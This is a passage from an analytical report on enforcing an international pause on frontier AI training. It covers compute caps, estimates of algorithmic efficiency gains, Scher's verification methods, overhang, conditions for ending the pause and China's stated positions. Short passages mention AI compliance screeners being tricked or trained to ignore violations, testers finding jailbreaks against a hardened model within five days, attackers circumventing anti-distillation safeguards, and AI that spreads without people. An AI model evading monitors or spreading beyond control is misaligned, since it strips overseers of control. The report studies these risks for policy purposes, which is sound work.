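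The hardware result also rests on incomplete data. Barnett could find the speed of the chips for only 23 of the 36 innovations. The other 13 include several recent methods whose experiments took more than 10^23 FLOP each, which would take 8 H100s about ten months. He also left out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and all post-training methods, so the research probably used more computation than his totals show. But researchers under a cap would waste less computation and choose ideas they could test with little of it.

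The experiments are also getting bigger. Excluding innovations that took almost no FLOP, the computation used to develop each one has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett expects that, if the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A cap at that level might slow research.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that good methods can make up for scarce hardware. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train it, while Meta used 30.8 million for a model that performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is right, the training would have taken 2,000 chips about two months, and a small laboratory could not hide nearly that many.

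### Gains that appear only at scale

A method that someone finds on a small machine may not help much at that scale. An earlier analysis estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain in small experiments. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same score. All the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test still left the total below 100.

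Two changes seem to explain most of the difference, because they help more as training runs get larger. One is the Transformer. The other is a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate a total gain of

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400.

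Counted in doublings, the first two account for 88% of it.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, because a method that matters at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. People in the industry also report that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint in larger ones. A secret research group would therefore need larger tests, which are easier to detect, to know which of its ideas worked.

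This evidence has weaknesses too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to large runs means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. It also suggests that better training data explains much of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared model changes with data changes since 2019 and found that the data changes seemed to matter more, though they call the simplest reading of their result naive. If they are right, a ban on research into training algorithms would miss much of the work that improves models.

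*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that researchers produced methods that suit large runs because they had more chips every year. Under a cap, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

The scale in question, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is also small by the standards of a moratorium. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in under three weeks. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it was already clear in small experiments. The need for larger tests would hold back someone with a single server much more than a government with a few hundred hidden chips.

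### Scher's catalogue

If compute caps don't stop this research, governments could ban some of it directly. The Scher draft does so, mainly for research likely to advance frontier AI. It might also cover methods that would undermine verification, such as training across scattered sites. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance, grouped by what they target:

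| Target | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, code review by AI, review before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, allowing only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Protecting model weights, keeping methods secret |

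He considers three kinds of violator: a state running a secret project, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics or other small groups with few resources. He does not try to define which research to ban. Someone would have to do that first, because inspectors couldn't otherwise recognise a violation.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. Like Rahman, he cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme, which he notes has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. Rewards would work best against a company, where many employees would know about a forbidden project. If informants were also offered asylum, rewards might work against a state. Neither measure would do much to expose two academics who work alone and tell nobody.

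Inspectors could also ask researchers, and officials likely to know of a secret project, what they had worked on since the ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a similar right to question staff. Scher suggests the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few scientists would expose their government in front of its representative. Interviews would therefore mostly catch companies and known academics. If a state ran the secret project, they might at best produce inconsistencies for intelligence agencies to follow up.

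Resident auditors would work full-time inside the main AI organisations, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The treaty body would provide the auditors, whereas Anthropic itself chose METR. Auditors could catch a company that broke the rules, but one stationed at OpenAI would learn nothing about research in a military laboratory or on a professor's own computer.

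An AI system could screen much more material than human auditors could. It would read all of an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, such as a program that contains a new training algorithm, so inspectors would not have to see the rest. Inspectors would need proof that the organisation had submitted everything, and that nobody had tricked the AI system or trained it to ignore violations. This too would mainly catch violations at companies, including those by employees acting without their managers' knowledge.

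Review before publication would require researchers in sensitive fields to submit their results to the authorities first. American law already restricts the publication of nuclear weapons designs and some patent applications. The rule would catch academics who want credit for their work and companies that publish by mistake, and it would keep new methods from reaching people with hidden chips. It would not affect a secret state project, which publishes nothing. It would also greatly change computer science, where researchers often share code publicly as they write it.

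The last of these six methods is to let monitored chips run only approved models, chosen because they can't or won't help with forbidden research. This would hinder companies and small groups that rent computing power, but not a state with its own hidden chips. Scher notes that nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and that the closest precedent, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record.

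None of the six is strong against a secret state project. Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against one, and that hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Inspectors could still make a secret discovery less useful by reviewing the code for every large training run on declared chips. A government that had secretly found a better training method could not openly use it on those chips, so it would also need hidden chips to train the model.

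### How many people would carry on

Most researchers would probably stop doing frontier AI research if governments made it a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and bases it on general reasoning about deterrence, not on data. He thinks tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If there were 30,000 researchers, his guess would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 still working.

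That would be a large reduction, but progress might not slow by the same proportion. The remaining researchers might be unusually able, or they might all work for one government. Criminal penalties deter people who fear prosecution, and a government running a secret project can promise its scientists that they won't be prosecuted. The guess is much more plausible for private research in countries that enforce the ban.

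### When AI systems do the research

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. In some ways this would make prohibited research easier to hide. A project that relies on human experts has to recruit them, and any of them might reveal it. AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware. Once AI systems can do the research well enough, a violator needs only chips and a copy of the model.

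Using AI systems to do research would also make some monitoring easier. Inspectors could record everything such a system reads and writes, which would be unacceptable, and often illegal, with a human scientist. Many AI companies already run automated filters on their own models to detect prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to those uses without much difficulty. Proving to foreign inspectors that the filter covers every chip would be much harder.

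Governments could try to prevent such systems from existing. Scher's example is a rule that would limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of AI research. But the rule would make new models worse at programming, a skill many customers want, and it wouldn't affect capable models that already exist. Those models' weights would need protection from theft, and Scher doubts that companies can stop a well-resourced state from stealing them.

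Even a very good AI researcher may run short of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

If a model's capability is limited by whichever is lower, the quality of the available methods or the training compute, then once the two are equal, making the methods ten times better changes nothing until compute also rises. A compute cap would then hold back even a brilliant automated researcher. Epoch AI considers the general argument suggestive but the evidence shaky, and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to overcome a shortage of compute.

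### The risk of a police state

In the 2023 debate that Ben West hosted, two opponents of a pause argued that enforcement strong enough to work would risk lasting global tyranny. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, more people can train a dangerous model. Much of the progress in methods comes from small experiments and ideas shared online, so stopping it would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. Doing that everywhere for decades would probably take a world government with very intrusive surveillance, which might not give up its powers when the pause ended. One of the two agreed that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but saw too little evidence that such a catastrophe was coming.

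Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, thinks governments should try hard to gain the ability to slow AI development. But he calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is doing illicit research "extremely scary", and much scarier than monitoring chips. He argues that the United States might be confident that China was building no new data centres and still be unable to rule out a secret, state-backed search for better methods. Each government might then continue its own research because it expected the other to do the same.

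His main reply is that a pause of a few years might not need that much certainty. He thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling only compute and tightening the limits as methods improve. He is more optimistic about also banning the research within a single country. Governments already outlaw some work on chemical and biological weapons, and serious enforcement of such a law deters most people even if the government doesn't watch everyone.

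The surveillance could also be narrower than the objection implies. As long as frontier research depends on rare skills, inspectors would mainly watch tens of thousands of specialists and the organisations that employ them. Some of Scher's methods, such as monitoring software on work devices and secure offices that ban phones, would still burden those people heavily. He warns that governments could misuse the more intrusive methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Rewards for whistleblowers carry much less of that risk.

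Carlsmith suggests limiting abuse by dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. Either safeguard could fail. A government can renew an emergency power indefinitely, for example. He points out that unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power in a company or a state. Another participant in the 2023 debate replied that people and states would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule.

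That reply makes tyranny less likely, but it also implies that a pause would fail if it came to depend on total surveillance. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ban meant to last decades than against one meant to last a few years. During a shorter pause, governments could leave most small-scale research legal and lower the compute cap as methods improve. They would then have to notice each improvement, including any that their inventors kept secret.

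## How algorithmic progress and chip growth weaken a cap over time

A cap set at a fixed number of FLOP gets weaker every year because better methods let developers train stronger models without exceeding it and let a violator train a forbidden model on fewer chips. A separate problem is that when the pause ends, developers can use all the chips and methods that have accumulated in the meantime. Critics in 2023 called this the overhang.

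*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which frontier models were gaining about 0.55 points a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods and data would still add about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). On these figures, a cap that froze training compute would slow progress by a little under half.

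### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers usually express gains in algorithmic efficiency as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. In 2024 Ho and several co-authors put it at about 3×, using data on pre-training from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this alongside Amodei's guess of about 4× and an estimate of 3× based on falling prices. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Amodei's figure is a guess and the price-based estimate reflects the price of running models, not the cost of training them.

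In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues arrived at about 6×. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of

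exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on k, and the estimate of k comes from only 12 models. Using the two older Llama families gives 5× and 4×, but using Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Extra compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the progress is attributed to better methods. The full range is 1× to 50×.

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), which covers how quickly others can match a capability that someone has already reached. For each of various scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line and about 60× on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from 2× to almost 30,000×, which suggests the method is very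 noisy. A commenter objected that two models with unusually high training compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. His overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, and the commenter agreed that 3× was too low for catching up.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The 3× figure leaves out post-training. The 6× figure leaves out distilled models, which Scher's estimates include. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed, and Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier language model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute came from using more compute for inference. Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025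 papers, now guesses 10× a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

The catch-up rate is the right estimate for a violator trying to reproduce a model from before the pause, because the violator may be able to distil that model. It probably overstates how fast a violator could surpass that model, since a distilled model rarely outperforms the original. For models stronger than any yet trained, the lower estimates are a better guide.

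### The shrinking run

Suppose a frontier training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If efficiency improves r-fold a year, the same run, finished in the same time, needs a tenth as many chips after

1 ÷ log₁₀(r) years.

| Yearly gain | Fits on 10,000 chips after | Fits on 1,000 chips after | Fits on 16 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 12.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
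| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 16× | 10 months | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

Satellite searches start to miss sites at around 10,000 chips, and the Scher draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. The last column is the least reliable because it assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate until the compute needed has fallen more than 6,000-fold. A model of a given ability must require some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows how much.

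Growth in chip production weakens a cap further if the violator can keep acquiring new chips. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the violator kept acquiring a constant share of it and training methods improved threefold a year, it could multiply its effective training by 7.5 each year and by ten in about 14 months. If a registry caught every new chip, the violator would have only its ageing stock and the gain from better methods.

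Legal training runs would also produce more capable models over time. Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, a permitted run would match the largest runs known in late 2025 after about 5.7 years if algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year, or 3.5 years if it grew 6×. The Scher draft's safety margin would last that long if nobody lowered the cap or restricted research.

### Whether a pause would slow these gains

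These rates come from a period when researchers could publish freely and compute for the largest training runs was growing about 5× a year (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A moratorium would change both conditions, so efficiency should improve more slowly.

How much algorithmic progress weakens a cap depends partly on why efficiency improved. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so developers who trained larger models each year measured a larger gain from an invention they already had. A cap would stop that source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of about 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have improved efficiency only 20×, or 1.35× a year. By comparison, the usual rule of thumb is that hardware improved 32× over a decade.

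Epoch AI, however, points out that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. It thinks the more likely explanation is better data, which developers could keep improving under a compute cap.

Even at Ho's guess of 10× a year, the compute needed to match a frontier run would take ten years to fall tenfold if restrictions made progress ten times slower, and two years if they halved its pace. No one has measured how much a real ban would slow progress. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

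### The overhang argument

As Astral Codex Ten set out the argument in 2023, a six-month pause might slow the invention of new methods very slightly but would not slow hardware at all. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use six months of hardware improvements, and AI would improve in one jump. This could make AI more dangerous, because gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. One opponent of a pause added that existing models would improve during it, because cheaper chips would let them work on each problem for longer.

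A longer pause could lead to a much larger jump in AI capabilities. If chip output kept growing 2.5-fold a year through a five-year pause, factories would be producing about 100 times as much computing power a year at the end as at the start. But the jump would be sudden only if chip output did keep growing, a shortage of compute were holding AI back, and governments lifted the limits all at once.

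*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, questions whether chips would keep improving at the same rate under a ban. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs, so a ban would reduce the money available for developing better chips. The effect would be weaker under most current proposals, because companies could still run models for customers and would want more chips to do so.

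AI Impacts also searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get those engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years without quite returning to the old trend. Optical cables show a similar curve, but technical difficulties caused that pause, not a ban. A forum thread about the post, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, mentions the US navy between the world wars as another partial match, though other great powers' navies showed nothing similar.

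This makes overhang look uncommon, but it is limited evidence about AI. The relevant comparison is a ban that governments later lifted completely, and few of these technologies went through one. A reader of AI Impacts also suggested that research was the bottleneck for many technologies, while for AI it might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if governments paused training.

That objection also affects the other half of the critics' case. If compute is the bottleneck, methods should improve slowly under a cap, so the cap would stay fairly effective until the pause ended. If methods and data matter more, the cap would weaken sooner, but the extra chips would add less once the pause ended. It is therefore hard to argue both that a cap would weaken quickly and that ending it would cause a large jump. The two complaints overlap mainly in methods that researchers invent during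 the pause but that only work well in large runs, since these would go unused until large runs resumed and then add to the jump.

AI Impacts doubts that a ban would end suddenly. Governments often extend temporary rules, and when they lift a ban they tend to leave some restrictions in place. Investors and students would also have moved to other fields. AI Impacts considers overhang plausible but expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate. This argument offers little comfort to someone who fears an indefinite pause, because it relies on the pause being hard to end.

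### Lowering the cap and restarting slowly

Governments could limit the overhang by restricting chip production as well as training, as the hardwired pause would. This would stop hardware from accumulating, though methods would still improve.

Officials could also lower the cap on a schedule. To keep the strongest legal model at the same level while efficiency improved 3× a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. That is below the limit for unrestricted training in the Scher draft. A cap of 10^27 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the 10^24 cap would have to fall to 10^19 FLOP, less than a day's work for one H100. Since the true rate is so uncertain, officials would do better to treat the schedule as a default and adjust it when tests show faster or slower progress.

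Lowering the cap over time would keep legal models from getting stronger, but it wouldn't make the cap harder to violate, because the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls each year regardless of the law. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites, and the rules would cover a growing number of law-abiding laboratories.

At the end of the pause, governments could raise the cap in steps. If chips had become 100 times more plentiful, tripling the cap every six months would spread the increase over about two years, giving developers time to test each generation of models before training the next. The opponent of a pause who worried about existing models doubted that politicians would manage such a schedule, and expected the timing to become a partisan fight that had little to do with safety research.

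### Conditions for ending the agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the fullest treatment of when to raise a cap. Finke assumes that NATO members and China have signed an agreement like the Scher draft, and that some states with less ability to build frontier AI have not. He then grades seven kinds of condition by four standards: accuracy, verifiability, sovereignty and precedent. A condition is accurate if it tracks the real danger even when companies try to game it, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a state can still leave the agreement, and it has precedent if similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

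| Condition for raising or ending the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
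| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The condition that best tracks the danger is among the hardest to write into a rule for ending the pause. One option is to end it only once a capable model never produces harmful output under attack. Finke describes a developer that tried to build a system to resist such attacks and opened it to the public. Within five days, several testers had found attacks that worked on all ten test cases. Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could stage them.

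A fixed end date is simple, but it encourages the surge that critics of a pause fear, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last year buying chips and preparing data. Finke nevertheless recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties can't agree on conditions by the end of the term, they can extend the pause for two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice. He chose that period because it is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so the signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

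This plan gives too much power to a government that wants to resume training. It could reject every proposed condition for five years, refuse an extension and let the agreement end with no staged restart. Making gradual increases the default would remove much of the incentive to do this. The cap would also need to fall during the five years. If the number of chips needed for a given training run fell by a factor of three each year, a run that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need only about 400 by the end.

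He surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single member. Even a treaty with no end date can end when one member leaves. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits.

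### What governments could not reverse

If governments wait to start a pause, methods may have improved and chips may have spread further by the time it begins. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He calls models "catastrophically dangerous" if they could cause a catastrophe themselves, help to build a model that could, or do either after modification.

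| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new training paradigms and inference scaling; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate and spread without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; better distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
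| Reversible | Subverted chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the reasons behind the top row are strong. Governments can't make people forget a published method. A model's weights are easy to copy, and those of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Even if a developer deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it might not be able to prove this to a rival government. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it, so once it was trained, inspectors would have to control far smaller clusters.

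Most of the reversible developments are political. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, but by then developers may be able to train stronger models within the cap and carry out forbidden runs on fewer chips. Barnett estimates the yearly efficiency gain at 3× to 60×. At those rates, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would need only one in about three to ten years. He thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

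He finds no clear point of no return that governments could wait for. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. He therefore wants governments to start with measures that don't require a pause, such as tracking chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying hardware.

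## China's incentives and stated positions

A worldwide cap needs China's consent, because only Beijing can admit inspectors to Chinese chip factories and data centres. Nobody has directly tested whether China would agree, since the US government has not proposed a pause, though critics of a moratorium often say China never will. The evidence so far is what Chinese officials have said, what they have agreed to in talks with Washington, and what China would gain or lose.

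### What officials have said

China set out its general position well before the 2026 calls to slow down. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports every country's equal right to develop AI and calls for AI to stay under human control. It also opposes using exclusive groups or technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The plan covers safety testing, wider use of AI and help for developing countries. Both documents give the United Nations a leading role, and neither proposes a limit on training.

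On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development of AI". Journalists treat this statement as a refusal more often than any other.

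Guo's answer was less clearly a refusal than many reports suggested. According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, the question he was asked combined the calls for a slowdown with Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened US national security. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei had also urged Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China. Guo may have been rejecting the slowdown, the description of China as a threat, or both. In the reported remarks, he didn't say how China would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries.

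Later statements were friendlier but no more specific. On 28 September Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). On 13 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked for more cooperation on AI and objected to treating too much of it as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Six days later Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His statement repeats a principle from the 2023 initiative, so it is weak evidence that his position has changed.

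Chinese officials accept strict controls on AI at home. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. According to the article, Chinese leaders treat domestic regulation and international competition as separate matters and remain unwilling to accept outside limits on development.

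### The dialogue with Washington

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit followed within days. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of what they agreed. In both, the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and hold another exchange in November (Washington said "by November"). The accounts are otherwise nearly identical, except that Washington wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

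Both sides then described what they wanted from that exchange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Chinese social media account Yuyuan Tantian, which belongs to the state broadcaster, gave a more detailed list after speaking to people involved in the talks. 玉渊谭天, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the two sides to discuss:

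- **Risk levels.** They would define a major risk and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.
- **Incident reports.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.
- **Participation.** China would take a full part in international discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

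None of this would limit training. The second item is still relevant to a moratorium, because it would require each government to disclose embarrassing information to a rival and accept consequences for keeping it secret. A government that refused even that would be very unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November and said both sides had confirmed it. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did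 not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the summit, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether either government would accept verification. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

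### Chinese scholars and scientists

The fullest Chinese critique of a pause is *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), in which researchers at a Fudan University centre on AI governance respond to Anthropic's June report. It makes three arguments about enforcement. Companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and no independent body exists to check them. AI would go through several generations while governments negotiated. Thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups work on AI, so no agreement could cover them all.

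The last of these, like Villasenor's argument, does not account for how few groups can afford a frontier training run. The point about secrecy is stronger, particularly because the Fudan researchers apply it to the United States. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks. Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about hidden American military data centres as the American critics who worry about Chinese ones.

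The Fudan researchers also doubt Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before it published the report, a week after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. The researchers argue that a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and would extend Anthropic's advantage. They expect no state to restrain itself voluntarily.

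Prominent scientists made related arguments at a forum in Hong Kong, The Free Press Journal reported in December. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace but also called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know when a model will cross the limits set for it.

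Gao's exception matters more than his slogan because it could require limits on training. If regulators can't tell before training whether a model will be able to rewrite its goals, as Xue's warning suggests, they can prevent such a model only by restricting what is trained. Gao didn't draw that conclusion, but he and Anthropic seem to disagree less about whether any AI should be off limits than about how close such systems are and who should decide.

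### How far behind China is

China has more reason to accept a pause if it expects to lose the AI race. The newsletter ChinaTalk combined earlier estimates to work out how far Chinese developers trail American ones and how much of their progress depends on following them.

Based on public release dates, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk estimates that the true US lead is about two months longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

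The Institute for Progress approached the question through computing power. It estimated that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies recover some of that by distilling American models. The institute put the gain at about 6.5 months, based partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model:

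13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months,

which is close to the gap Epoch observed. ChinaTalk reverses the calculation. It adds the 6.5 months to Epoch's seven and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

| Source | What it measures | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Gap between public releases | 7 |
| ChinaTalk | The same gap, allowing for unreleased American models | about 9 |
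| Institute for Progress | Lead from compute alone | 13 |
| Institute for Progress | Lead after Chinese distillation | 6.5 |
| ChinaTalk | Lead if China could not follow American work | 13–14 |
| AI Futures Project | Time for China to catch up if the United States halted | about 12 |

The institute's estimate of a 6.5-month lead and ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months are not independent, because both rely on the same scarce evidence about distillation. ChinaTalk's author suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months by following. Chinese companies can also buy older training data cheaply, copy methods that American companies have proven, and benefit from stolen secrets. The author calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another.

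Distilling US models may be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and the code a model writes and the actions it takes remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

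Chinese companies are more optimistic. On 27 November an executive at the developer Zhipu predicted that Chinese models would break through within 24 months and might overtake foreign ones, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026). Zhipu is a listed company, so it has an interest in making such forecasts. But if Beijing believes them, it will see less reason to stop training frontier models.

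### What a US slowdown would do to Chinese AI

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese AI progress depends more on American progress than many Americans assume. These Americans expect that if US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would continue at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk examines two kinds of slowdown.

American companies could keep developing models but wait longer to release them. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' best models might stay the same or even widen.

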